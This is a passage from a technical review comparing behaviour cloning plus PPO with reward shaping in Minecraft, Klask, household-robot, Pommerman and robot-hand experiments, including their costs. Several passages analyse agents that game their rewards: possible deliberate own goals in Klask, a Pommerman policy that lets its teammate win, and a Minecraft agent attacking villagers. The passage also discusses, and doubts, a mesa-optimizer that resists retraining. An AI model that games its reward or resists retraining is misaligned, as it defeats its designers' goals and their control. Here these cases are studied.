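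The agent seems to have mistaken the villager for a tree trunk. In one recording it punched the villager for a few seconds, then looked up and chopped the logs above, as it does with a real tree. The scene was contrived, and when villagers were free to move, they usually ran off and the agent stopped attacking them. Jucys and colleagues studied only this trained agent, not the clone it started from, so the confusion could have come from the videos or the later training.

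Either way, little in PPO training would have removed the attack. The agent was rewarded for obtaining items on the way to a pickaxe and was not penalised for harming villagers, so the attack only lost it a few seconds. It would also rarely have met a motionless villager under a tree during training. The researchers tried blocking any attack that the agent gave a probability below 99%. This saved the villager, but the agent then got stuck trying to dig and could no longer do its task.

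### A policy that would not change

One project tried to retrain the released Minecraft policies for other goals. The most ambitious goal was to make an iron sword, with training split into five phases that each rewarded the materials for the next part of the job. This failed across a wide range of learning rates and KL penalties, as the agent either kept its old behaviour or began to wander at random.

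The researchers suggest that the policy had become a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the goal its training rewards. On this reading, the agent resisted the new reward because it was still pursuing a goal it had learned from imitating people.

A simpler explanation is that the agent may seldom or never have reached the later rewards. Each phase lasted 10,000 game ticks, or a little over eight minutes of play, on ten copies of the game. That gives at most 100,000 steps, compared with the 16.8 billion that Baker and colleagues used. The sword also requires smelting iron, which the general clone had failed to do.

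Without a useful reward, the policy's behaviour depends largely on the strength of the KL penalty. A strong penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, so it seems stuck in old habits. If the penalty is weak, noise and the critic's errors can shift the policy, and it seems to wander. The project produced these two outcomes.

The rewards were also badly scaled. The researchers made them large to override the old behaviour, but large rewards can also make the critic's early errors large. They subtracted 0.1 per tick and 50 for dying, so staying alive for 25 seconds lost as much reward as dying. If death ended the episode, an agent with no prospect of getting the next item would get a higher return by dying at once.

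The project's other experiments fit this account. When the researchers rewarded exploration and penalised damage and death, the agent became better at crossing terrain and avoiding monsters. It already moved around constantly, so it encountered these rewards all the time. When they rewarded only collecting items, it gathered them well but never learnt to eat or build a shelter, and kept dying of hunger or at night. The researchers attributed this to a starting policy that lacked those skills.

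If the policy had a goal of its own that training could not easily change, it should have kept pursuing that goal under the exploration reward too, instead of wandering. This doesn't rule out a mesa-optimizer, but the failure gives no reason to believe there is one. A better test would start the agent with iron ore and a furnace, check that it sometimes smelts, and train it for much longer. If it regularly earned the reward for smelting and still didn't learn to smelt more often, poor coverage would no longer explain the failure.

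## Which approach performs better in direct comparisons?

On long tasks, behaviour cloning followed by PPO has usually matched or beaten learning from scratch on a shaped reward, with much less trial-and-error training. On short tasks where the designer can reward progress at nearly every step, shaping alone has done just as well. But most of the comparisons change several things at once, so they are better evidence about whole systems than about cloning or shaping itself.

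### Klask: every combination of start and reward

In the tabletop game Klask, each player moves a peg with a magnet under the board and tries to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. Letting the peg fall into one's own goal counts against the player. Sohm and colleagues simulated the game and used PPO to train policies under all four combinations of starting policy (random or behaviour-cloned) and reward (sparse or shaped).

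The sparse reward was 10 for scoring and −10 for conceding. The shaped reward kept both terms and added others, including −10 for dropping the peg into the agent's own goal and small rewards for touching the ball, speeding it up and moving it towards the opponent's goal. An episode ended when either side scored, when a peg fell into a goal, or after five seconds (250 steps). The team trained five policies for each combination and tested each one over 1,000 episodes against the same fixed opponent. In the table, an own goal means the agent's peg fell into its own goal.

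| Start and reward | Own goals per episode | Episode length (steps) | Goals scored per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, sparse | 0.34 | 97.9 | 0.123 |
| Cloned, sparse | 0.13 | 136.3 | 0.138 |
| Random, shaped | 0.051 | 153.2 | 0.130 |
| Cloned, shaped | 0.067 | 149.9 | 0.128 |

Cloning helped only under the sparse reward, where it cut own goals by 62% and made episodes 38.4 steps longer. Only the change in episode length is statistically clear (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 74.5 steps), because own-goal rates varied too much between runs. Two of the five policies with a random start put their peg in their own goal in 56% and 49% of episodes, while the other three did so in 18% to 29%. No cloned policy went above 24%. Cloning may therefore have helped mainly by preventing an occasional very bad run.

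Cloning made no detectable difference under the shaped reward. In an early trial with one run per condition, it had appeared to reduce performance, but that effect disappeared when Sohm and colleagues added runs and changed the opponent. Several of the results below are also based on one or two runs.

Shaping alone led to fewer own goals than cloning alone, 5.1% against 13%. This comparison favours shaping, because the shaped reward penalises own goals and the sparse reward has no term for them. The sparse reward may even have encouraged them. If an own goal ended the episode with a reward of zero, as the list of terms implies, an agent that expected to concede more often than it scored would do better by dropping its peg into the goal at once. The two bad runs would then be cases of specification gaming. Sohm and colleagues attribute them to the agent wandering into its goal early in training,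 and their results fit either explanation. Both rewards give the same reward for scoring a goal, and the four combinations differ by at most 0.015 goals scored per episode, with no clear difference between them.

Sohm and colleagues do not say whose play they cloned for this experiment. Their dataset contains 27 minutes of human games and 5 million steps played by a PPO agent, which had learnt from shaped rewards that faded over training. If they cloned that agent, the "cloned, sparse" policy had already benefited indirectly from shaping.

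Sohm and colleagues tested cloning without any reinforcement learning by training clones on between 80,000 and 5 million steps of the same agent's play. Clones trained on more data predicted the agent's moves better, but their goal difference stayed about 0.015 per episode below the agent's at every dataset size.

### Finding objects in unfamiliar houses

Ramrakhya and colleagues entered their chair-finding robot in the 2022 Habitat challenge, a public competition in which robots search simulated houses. The table shows results on the competition's standard test.

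| Entry | Training | Success | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO | PPO from scratch | 26% | 12% |
| ProcTHOR-Large | Reinforcement learning in 10,000 generated houses | 54% | 32% |
| Habitat-Web | Cloning of human demonstrations | 55% | 22% |
| Stretch | Separate modules for mapping and exploring | 60% | 34% |
| Ramrakhya and colleagues | Cloning then PPO | 65% | 33% |

Two entries whose teams had not published their methods scored 66% and 68%. On the competition's other test, they scored 60% and 64%, while Ramrakhya and colleagues again scored 65%.

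The 39-point lead over PPO from scratch is weak evidence against reward shaping because the entries used different networks, training houses and image processing, any of which could account for much of the gap. Ramrakhya and colleagues showed that their own robot learnt nothing from scratch on a sparse reward, but they did not train the same network from scratch on a shaped one. A lead of a few points also means little on this benchmark. When the team reviewed 592 of its best policy's failures in validation houses, 27% were episodes in which the robot had reached a correct object that the dataset failed to label, and another 9% came from defects in the map of where the robot could move.

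The evidence that PPO improves on cloning is stronger, because that comparison uses the same network and data. After cloning on all 77,000 demonstrations, PPO raised success in validation houses from 64.1% to 70.4%. With only 35,000 demonstrations, cloning followed by PPO reached 66.4%, more than cloning alone achieved with all 77,000.

#### A strong system without demonstrations

In *PoliFormer*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a large transformer from scratch with a distributed version of PPO, using 192 copies of the simulator and 150,000 generated houses. The transformer found the requested object in 85.5% of episodes on CHORES-S, a benchmark of household robot tasks, compared with about 57% for the previous best system, SPOC, which was trained by behaviour cloning. Giving SPOC 2.3 million demonstrations instead of 100,000 did not significantly improve its performance, and Zeng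 and colleagues suspect that the demonstrations contained too few recoveries from mistakes.

Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned a version of SPOC with PPO on a sparse reward and compared it with PoliFormer's method under both sparse and shaped rewards. They describe the shaped rewards as hand-coded by experts for each task. "Fetching" in the table means finding an object and picking it up, while "picking up" starts with the object in view. All figures are success rates in houses the robot had not trained in.

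| Task | Cloning only | Cloning then PPO, sparse | From scratch, sparse | From scratch, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an object | 55.0% | 85.0% | 14.5% | 85.5% |
| Picking up | 90.1% | 91.8% | 0.0% | 90.1% |
| Fetching | 14.0% | 66.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Visiting every room | 40.5% | 70.4% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Training from scratch with hand-designed reward shaping did as well as behaviour cloning followed by PPO at finding an object and at picking one up, but it took far more training. Finding an object took 300 million steps from scratch and 20 million after cloning, not counting the demonstrations.

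The performance gap appears on the two longer tasks. With a shaped reward, the policy learnt to find objects and, in a separate run, to pick them up, but it never succeeded at doing one after the other. Hu and colleagues trained the shaped-reward systems until they stopped improving, so too little training is unlikely to explain the failure. However, this result comes from one particular reward. A designer who spent longer on it might have found one that worked, though that search is part of the difficulty of shaping.

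The clone did not need to have seen the exact task. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the same clone on three kinds of instruction that were missing from its demonstrations, again with a sparse reward:

| Example instruction | Cloning then PPO, sparse | From scratch, shaped | Cloning with extra demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Find the largest apple" | 71.0% | 36.1% | 54.5% |
| "Go to the kitchen" | 91.6% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
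| "Find something I can sit on" | 79.7% | 53.8% | 62.4% |

A behaviour-cloned policy that can already search a house will sometimes stop beside the largest apple by chance, and PPO can learn from those successes. When PoliFormer's method was trained from scratch on this task, it reached 57.0% with a sparse reward and did worse with the shaped reward.

The policies also worked in a real apartment. With six objects and three starting positions, the fine-tuned policy found its target in 17 of 18 attempts, PoliFormer in 15 and the behaviour-cloned policy in 9. The difference between 17 and 15 could easily be due to chance.

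SPOC's demonstrations were shortest paths computed by a program. This seems to conflict with the chair-finding results, in which Ramrakhya and colleagues got a nearly useless clone from shortest paths. The number of houses may explain the difference. Ramrakhya and colleagues had 120 scanned buildings, while Hu and colleagues had 150,000 generated houses, far too many for a policy to memorise. Neither team tested this explanation.

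Hu and colleagues added penalties one at a time after fine-tuning on the fetching task, though they did not combine cloning with PoliFormer's shaped reward. A penalty of 0.5 per collision cut collisions from 10.0 to 3.1 per episode, while success barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.7%. A penalty of 0.01 per step shortened episodes from 258 steps to 223 and lowered success to 65.7%. So after cloning, the designer no longer needs extra reward terms to get the robot to its first success, but can still use them to influence how it does the task.

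### Tasks that needed both

#### Minecraft

Baker and colleagues combined behaviour cloning with a milestone reward. They wrote the reward by working backwards from the diamond pickaxe, listing what each item requires, and then adding a few useful extras such as torches.

| Item | Number rewarded | Reward for each | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
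| Stick | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Diamond | no limit | 8/3 | no limit |
| Diamond pickaxe | no limit | 8 | no limit |

An agent that collects everything up to the iron pickaxe earns a reward of 24. The three diamonds for a diamond pickaxe add 8, and the pickaxe adds 8 more. Limits on the early items prevent the agent from earning reward by chopping wood for the whole episode.

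The starting policy made a very large difference under this reward:

- **Random start.** The agent earned almost nothing. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, but never learnt to collect logs reliably.
- **General clone.** The agent earned about 13, close to the 8 available for wood and stone items plus the 4 for iron ore. It never smelted iron.
- **Early-game clone.** The agent earned about 25. It obtained diamonds in almost 20% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%.

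Human players given the same ten minutes and the same goal obtained diamonds in 15% of episodes and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%. They made an iron pickaxe in 57%, compared with more than 80% for the best policy.

In Klask, cloning added nothing once the reward was shaped. This result probably differs from the one in Minecraft because Klask's shaped reward uses the ball's position to give the policy feedback at every step. In Minecraft, milestones can be thousands of actions apart, and people often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. A policy that acts at random doesn't even get the first log, so a milestone reward helps it no more than a sparse one.

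The milestones can also mislead the agent. The quickest way to earn the cobblestone reward is to dig straight down as soon as the wooden pickaxe is ready, leaving the crafting table on the surface. But the agent then needs a crafting table to make the cobblestone into a stone pickaxe.

Baker and colleagues did not try rewarding only the diamond pickaxe, which would almost certainly have failed when starting from either of their clones, since neither showed any sign of making iron tools before reinforcement learning. Their result is therefore strong evidence that cloning can make a shaped reward work, but it provides no evidence that an agent trained by cloning can do without one.

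#### Pommerman

In Pommerman, a simplified version of the video game *Bomberman*, two teams of two try to blow each other up on an 11-by-11 board. In *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Meisheri, Shelke and colleagues (2019) cloned a hand-written program from 50,000 games, then trained the clone with PPO for another 100,000 games.

With plain PPO, the policy stopped placing bombs. Players need bombs to kill opponents and break through wooden walls, but can easily die from their own. The policy stayed in its corner and won mainly when its teammate killed the opponents or an opponent blew itself up. The whole team received the reward for winning, so the policy could earn it while doing very little.

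Meisheri and colleagues got a better policy by making several changes together:

- They paid 1 for a game that ended with both opponents dead and 0.5 if one was dead. If both survived, the reward was −1.
- They removed the teammate at the start of each game, so that it couldn't win on the policy's behalf.
- They trained the policy against opponents that stood still, then against opponents without bombs, and only then against the full program.
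- In some training games, they blocked moves that would kill the policy at once, or took over for a few steps when it got stuck in a loop.

A run with the same sequence of opponents but an unchanged reward got worse when the opponents began to move. Its reward was −1 for a draw as well as for a loss, so killing one opponent earned it nothing. Cloning had given the policy the game's basic skills, but a reward for winning was not enough to preserve and improve them. Each version of the training seems to have been run only once, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

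PPO's gains were also small. Against the original program, the clone won 33.1% of 1,000 games and lost 41.8%. After the full training, it won 34.7% and lost 37.9%, but chance could easily explain the rise in wins. The hand-written rules for avoiding fatal moves and breaking out of loops helped much more. When Meisheri and colleagues applied them during testing, the clone won 75.6% and lost 12.6% without any reinforcement learning. The PPO policy with the same rules won 77.8% and lost 8.8%, and that reduction in losses is probably not due to chance.

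### Robot hands

The largest reductions in practice time come from *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017). The paper tests a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 independent movements on four tasks. It compares training from scratch with its own method, DAPG, which includes a cloning term that fades during reinforcement learning. DAPG used a sparse reward, and the agents trained from scratch used either a sparse or a shaped one. The table shows how many hours of simulated practice each method needed to reach 90% success.

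| Task | DAPG, sparse | From scratch, shaped | From scratch, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a ball | 5.8 | 98 | never |
| Hammering a nail | 6.1 | 50 | never |
| Opening a door | 4.7 | 16.2 | never |
| Turning a pen | 3.3 | 96 | 322 |

The cloned policies usually failed on their own. The hammering policy, for example, could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. But the cloned policies were good enough starting points for DAPG to learn from a sparse reward, and it learnt 3.5 to 29 times faster than a policy trained from scratch with a shaped reward.

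Rajeswaran and colleagues describe their method as almost 30 times faster on the ball task, but their table gives 17 times for the ball and 29 for the pen. People found the pen task hard in virtual reality without a sense of touch, so its demonstrations came from another agent that had trained for a long time on a shaped reward. The 3.3 hours exclude that agent's training. The pen result therefore shows that demonstrations can transfer what an agent learned through shaping, but not that they can replace shaping.

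This comparison also did not use PPO. DAPG and the agents in the table used natural policy gradient, an older algorithm that scales each update by how much it would change the policy's action probabilities. This scaling serves a similar purpose to PPO's clip, so the results probably carry over broadly, but the exact savings may not. The fading cloning term, which cloning followed by PPO lacks, may account for part of the savings.

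The two methods also produced different behaviour. Policies trained on shaped rewards used strange grips, and those trained to move one ball did badly when its size or weight changed. DAPG's movements looked more human, and its policies handled such changes better. Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest that human strategies are robust but hard to express as a reward function.

That robustness has limits. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022) repeated the ball task with the original demonstrations. The policy succeeded more than 95% of the time in the 30-centimetre-wide region where it had trained, but only 69% of the time across the full 50-centimetre workspace. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) moved the method from simulation to physical hands and found that demonstrations sped up learning there too.

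### Vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models are large networks that take a camera image and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Developers train them mainly by behaviour cloning, so they are natural candidates for PPO fine-tuning. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested PPO on OpenVLA, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, using the task of moving an object from a table into a container.

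OpenVLA did badly on the task at first, so Liu and colleagues trained it on 140 demonstrations with behaviour cloning before starting PPO. This roughly halved the PPO training needed. With enough training, PPO reached a similar return without those demonstrations, although OpenVLA had already been trained by cloning on a large collection of other robot recordings.

The experiment used a "stage-based sparse reward", which the robot receives when it completes a stage of the task. This reward omits the usual terms for distance and speed, but it is closer to a milestone reward than to a reward for success alone. The experiment therefore supports behaviour cloning followed by PPO with light shaping.

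Liu and colleagues compared PPO with further cloning in conditions that the robot had not met in training, and the gain depended on what had changed:

| What changed | Examples | PPO compared with cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | New starting positions, an object that moves partway through | Much better |
| Meaning | New objects, containers and wordings | Moderately better |
| Appearance | New tables, textures and image noise | About the same |

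This pattern fits the compounding-error explanation, because PPO lets the robot practise recovering when the object is in the wrong place. Practising on the same 16 table surfaces doesn't similarly help it on a new surface.

PPO also did better than GRPO and DPO, two algorithms that are popular for language models. GRPO replaces the critic with the average result of a group of attempts, and DPO learns from pairs of better and worse attempts recorded in advance. Liu and colleagues suggest that group averages are unreliable when every action changes the situation the robot faces next. They ran each of these tests with two random seeds.

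Hu and colleagues' training collapsed when the actor and critic shared a network, but Liu and colleagues shared one and got about the same reward as with separate networks, in less time and with less memory. Liu and colleagues trained a small set of added weights and left most of the model unchanged, which may have protected the skills it learned from behaviour cloning.

*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the result of Liu and colleagues as a trade-off, in which PPO copes better with unfamiliar conditions but requires far more practice than cloning. In *Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, Valenti (2025) trained robot arms and hands on cloning and PPO losses at the same time, with simple rewards. The combination overfitted less than cloning alone but succeeded slightly less often on the tasks with the most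 joints to control.

### Walking robots

Legged locomotion is the main example in favour of keeping reward shaping rather than replacing it with demonstrations. Engineers still commonly train walking robots from scratch with PPO, a shaped reward and a fast simulator.

Walking suits reward shaping because the robot can earn reward at every timestep for staying upright and matching a target speed. An untrained robot soon falls over, but some attempts last longer or cover more ground, so PPO has something to reinforce from the first batch. The designer also needs reward terms for smooth, energy-efficient movement, whether the policy starts from cloned behaviour or from scratch.

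Demonstrations are harder to get for a robot with many joints than for a wheeled robot. A person can steer the chair-finding robot with six buttons, but can't easily command a dozen joints many times a second. Wasted practice also takes little time in a fast simulator. The Klask simulator, for instance, can run 20 million PPO steps in about 12 minutes on a single graphics card.

Some teams combine imitation with reinforcement learning even for walking robots. Zeng and colleagues cite a humanoid that Radosavovic and colleagues trained this way to walk outdoors. The popularity of reward shaping for walking robots shows that it works well enough there, but a controlled comparison with cloning would be stronger evidence.

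### Which comparisons isolate the method?

Few of these comparisons change only the starting policy, which would isolate the effect of cloning, or only the reward, which would isolate the effect of shaping.

| Comparison | Starting policy | Reward | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klask, cloned or random start | Changes | Same | None reported |
| Klask, sparse or shaped reward | Same | Changes | None reported |
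| Minecraft, cloned or random start | Changes | Same | KL penalty for the clones, entropy bonus for the random start |
| Household tasks, from scratch, sparse or shaped | Same | Changes | Amount of practice |
| Household tasks, cloned and sparse or scratch and shaped | Changes | Changes | Amount of practice, learning rate, network layout |
| Robot hand, DAPG or scratch and shaped | Changes | Changes | Cloning term during reinforcement learning |
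| Habitat challenge entries | Changes | Often unknown | Networks, training houses, image processing |

Only the Klask experiment isolates the effects of both the starting policy and the reward shaping, and its episodes last at most five seconds. The Minecraft comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the starting policy, since the difference in exploration terms is unlikely to explain why one agent made diamond pickaxes and another could not reliably collect logs.

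The most important comparison for a designer is between demonstrations with a simple reward and a carefully designed reward without demonstrations. This comparison necessarily changes both the starting policy and the reward. The results of Hu and colleagues and of Rajeswaran and colleagues favour demonstrations, but they can't show how much of the advantage would remain if the cloned policy also had the shaped reward. For household tasks, the missing experiment would fine-tune a cloned policy on PoliFormer's rewards. For Minecraft, it would fine-tune a clone that can already smelt iron, with a reward for the diamond pickaxe alone.

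## What does each approach cost?

Demonstrations require mainly human labour, and a designer can estimate how much in advance from the number of recordings. A shaped reward takes expert time and repeated training runs, and the number of attempts is hard to predict. Both approaches now take less effort, because programs can label or produce demonstrations, while fast simulators and language models now handle much of the trial and error in reward design. Both still need a reliable test of success.

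### Paying people to demonstrate

In *Habitat-Web*, Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues (2022) hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to steer a simulated robot from a web browser. Each worker saw the robot's camera view and an instruction such as "Find and go to chair", and moved the robot with the keyboard. A program checked that the robot in each submitted recording had ended up within a metre of the right kind of object.

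The team collected 80,000 recordings of people searching for objects. Ramrakhya and colleagues later estimated that this took about 2,894 hours of work and cost $50,000. Each recording therefore took just over two minutes and cost about 62 cents, or about $17 per hour of work. Using simulation kept the cost down, since a physical robot would have needed about 22,600 hours to perform the project's 29.3 million recorded actions, which include 12,000 recordings of a second task.

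The 77,000 demonstrations for the chair-finding robot took about 2,378 hours, which would cost around $41,000 at the same hourly rate. The later recordings helped much less than the earlier ones. PPO added 10.1 points of success to a policy cloned from 20,000 demonstrations, but only 6.3 points to one cloned from all 77,000. The table shows the labour cost of each extra point of final success, assuming every recording took the same time.

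| Demonstrations | Total hours | Success after PPO | Hours per extra point | Dollars per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 618 | about 62% | 10 | 170 |
| 35,000 | 1,081 | 66.4% | 105 | 1,800 |
| 77,000 | 2,378 | 70.4% | 320 | 5,600 |

A designer who stopped at 35,000 demonstrations would save more than half the labour and lose four points.

Improving the clone with PPO also took less human work than recording more demonstrations. Going from 20,000 to 77,000 demonstrations raised the success rate of cloning alone by 12.1 points and took about 1,760 hours of human work. PPO gained nearly as much from the smaller set, though it needed 300 million steps of practice on 16 graphics processors. Cloning also required computing power, since the team trained each clone for 500 million steps on 64 processors.

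### Labelling videos with an inverse dynamics model

Minecraft players have put an enormous amount of video online, but cloning can't use it directly because the videos don't record which keys the players pressed. Baker and colleagues filled in the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model, a network that works out which action a player took from the frames before and after it.

The difference from a policy lies in what each network can see:

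$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, \dots, o_T)$$

A cloned policy has only the frames up to the present, so it must infer what the player intends to do. The inverse dynamics model also uses later frames, which show the result of the action. If the inventory opens in the next frame, for example, the player almost certainly pressed the inventory key. This makes prediction much easier, and the model needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy to predict actions equally well.

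The procedure had four steps:

1. **Record some labelled play.** Contractors played Minecraft at $20 an hour while a program saved their screens, key presses and mouse movements.
2. **Train the inverse dynamics model.** It took in 128 frames at a time, or 6.4 seconds of play, and predicted the action at each frame. On recordings it had not trained on, it got 90.6% of key presses right.
3. **Label the videos.** The team found about 270,000 hours of video and kept roughly 70,000 after removing clips with overlays or from other versions of the game. The model moved through each video in overlapping windows. The team used only its predictions for the middle of each window, where it could see plenty of frames on both sides.
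4. **Clone the result.** The policy trained on the predicted actions as though people had recorded them.

Baker and colleagues put the cost of the labelled play this requires at about $2,000. They spent more because they discovered only afterwards how little play was enough. When they trained inverse dynamics models on different amounts of play and cloned policies from the resulting labels, crafting improved up to about 100 hours of play and then levelled off.

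| Labelled play | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probably enough for the inverse dynamics model | 100 | $2,000 |
| Used for the inverse dynamics model | 1,962 | about $40,000 |
| Used for all the reported results | 4,500 | about $90,000 |
| Whole project, including unused recordings | not stated | about $160,000 |

Paying contractors for 70,000 hours at the same rate would have cost $1.4 million, so even the $40,000 was a large saving. But cloning took about nine days on 720 V100 graphics processors, or 155,520 processor-hours. At a notional dollar per processor-hour, that is nearly four times the $40,000 the team paid for the labelled play it used, and 78 times the $2,000. The inverse dynamics model took only four days on 32 newer processors.

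Baker and colleagues released their trained policies, so other researchers can start from one without repeating the pretraining. The method also needs a large existing archive of videos of people doing the task through the same controls the agent will use. No such archive exists for steering a robot through scanned houses.

### Designing a reward by trial and error

A shaped reward has no unit price, so its total cost is harder to work out. A designer writes a reward, trains a policy, watches what it does, changes the reward and trains again. Each attempt takes a training run and some of an expert's time, and a failed attempt may leave little to reuse.

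Reward shaping failed on the second task in *Habitat-Web*, in which a robot had to find an object, pick it up, find a given piece of furniture and put the object on it. The shaped reward gave 5.5 for success, 1.5 for first seeing the object and 2 for a correct grab or release. It subtracted 3.5 for dropping the object far from its destination and a small amount for every step. It also rewarded exploring and then approaching the object efficiently. After 100 million steps, the policy had learnt to pick up an object it happened to see, but it had never completed the task. A policy cloned from 9,500 demonstrations succeeded 17.5% of the time when the objects were in new places, and 8.3% in new houses.

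A better reward function might have worked, but the team could only have found out by trying more of them. By contrast, adding demonstrations kept improving the cloned policy at every dataset size the team tried.

Shaping came much closer to cloning on the search task. Cloning 70,000 demonstrations gave 35.4% success in unfamiliar houses, while the best earlier system with a shaped reward reached 34.6%. That system also had extra training tasks to improve its perception, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the reward. Still, most of the $50,000 bought a lead of 0.8 percentage points over a system that needed no demonstrations.

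#### What reviewers found in published rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the rewards in 19 publications on self-driving cars, mostly from leading conferences and journals. Thirteen clearly used reward shaping and another two arguably did. The extra terms encouraged habits such as staying in the same lane or steering straight, which are usually sensible but sometimes dangerous. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error.

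Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that can expose a bad reward, most of which need no new training run. One measures how much risk a reward tolerates. Suppose a car gets 10 for arriving, −100 for crashing and zero for staying parked. If p is the chance of a crash, driving is worth more than staying parked whenever

$$10\,(1 - p) - 100\,p > 0$$

which holds for any p below 1/11. The reward therefore favours a trip with a 9% chance of a crash, and the designer can find this out with a pencil. Most of the published rewards, and in some cases all of them, failed tests belonging to the first three checks.

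The reviewers also repeat the standard textbook advice that a reward should measure outcomes, and that knowledge of how to behave belongs in the agent's starting policy or value estimates. Behaviour cloning follows this advice.

#### Rewards that fit only one algorithm

Tuning a reward by trial and error can also make it less reusable. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that designers can overfit a reward to a learning algorithm. Designers keep the version that works best with the algorithm and settings they test, and that version may work poorly with others. A team that later changes its algorithm may have to tune the reward again.

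In a controlled study, Booth and colleagues watched experts design rewards and saw signs of overfitting. The experts typically set each reward by judging how good the action was in that situation. Reinforcement learning maximises the total reward instead, so individually sensible rewards can together describe the wrong task. The bonus for forward steps in the corridor was a simple example.

### Starting again

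| What changes | Demonstrations | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| New buildings | May need new recordings | Can often stay the same |
| New task | Needs new recordings, unless the old clone sometimes succeeds | Needs a new reward |
| New algorithm or settings | Can stay the same | May need retuning |
| New controls | Needs new recordings | Can often stay the same |

Ramrakhya and colleagues ran into the first problem soon after the original project. A few months later, researchers released better scans of 120 buildings, followed by another 96. The team made 77,000 new recordings for the first set, and points out that keeping up this way would mean repeating the whole effort each time new buildings are released.

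Existing demonstrations can still be useful in new buildings. A clone trained in one collection of scanned buildings found its target in about 49% of episodes in another collection without further training, compared with 15.9% for an ordinary reinforcement-learning policy trained in that second collection. PPO fine-tuning can also use new buildings without new demonstrations, once somebody has labelled the objects there. A new task does not always require new demonstrations either, as Hu and colleagues showed by fine-tuning one clone for three unfamiliar kinds of instruction.

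### Fast simulation

Fast simulation lets a designer test a reward quickly. Sohm and colleagues can run 20 million PPO steps in about 12 minutes on one graphics card. The same number of steps would take 111 hours at the Klask robot's normal 50 steps a second. In simulation, a designer could test 40 rewards in an eight-hour day, and each test would take less time than the 27 minutes of human play in the dataset.

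The simulator is fast partly because its policy receives 12 numbers, which give the positions and speeds of the two pegs and the ball. The chair-finding robot needs a rendered camera image at every step and a much larger network to process it, so each attempt takes far more computation.

A fast simulator shortens PPO training in both approaches. It saves more time in reward shaping, where the designer has to repeat the training many times. It does little to speed up the collection of demonstrations, because people still have to play at human speed.

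### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. Eureka, a system from 2023, gives a language model a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and the model writes several rewards as short programs. Eureka then trains a policy on each reward with reinforcement learning and keeps the reward whose policy does best at the task. It gives the model statistics on how each term of that reward changed during training and prompts the model for improved versions.

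*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round of this process on a task where a robot arm presses a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which ran without errors, but the policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. The language model had no reliable way to identify the better rewards in advance, so the search required training a policy on every one.

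Later systems changed how the search works. REvolve (2025) keeps several groups of promising rewards instead of only the best one. RF-Agent (2025) explores a tree of revisions. RDA (2026) replaces the task's official score with a vision-language model that evaluates images of the robot's attempts.

The 2026 comparison ran six published systems on up to 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. Of the six, REvolve did best overall, and the others were hard to rank. The researchers also tested 30 refinements, many from earlier papers, and only four clearly helped. A few simple changes to RDA produced the two strongest methods in the study.

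Such a search replaces expert time with computing. Most systems in the comparison trained 40 policies per task, eight in each of five rounds. At 12 minutes each, 40 training runs in the Klask simulator would take eight hours on one graphics card. Fine-tuning the chair-finding robot's clone took a single run of 300 million steps, and 40 runs of that length would need 12 billion.

A smaller search may be good enough. A system called CARD used about a tenth as much training as the others, and its results were worse, but by less than that difference would suggest. Extra rounds of search also brought diminishing returns, probably because the language model mostly adjusted the weights of existing reward terms instead of trying new ones.

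The comparison covers only robot control and includes no policies cloned from demonstrations. It therefore does not show whether a language model could have written a working reward for Hu and colleagues' fetching task, where the experts' shaped reward never produced a success.

### Demonstrations without people

Programs can make demonstrations cheaper too, although more of them may not help, as with the exploration script for the chair-finding robot.

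Sohm and colleagues added to their 27 minutes of human play in two ways. Because a Klask board is symmetrical, they could mirror each recording along both axes and get four times as much data with almost no extra work. They also recorded about 28 hours of play from their PPO agent, but training that agent had required a shaped reward.

Language models may lower this cost as well. The 2026 comparison suggests that future models may be able to write programs that control robots directly. Such a program could also act as a demonstrator, and it would not need to be trained with a shaped reward.

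### The test of success

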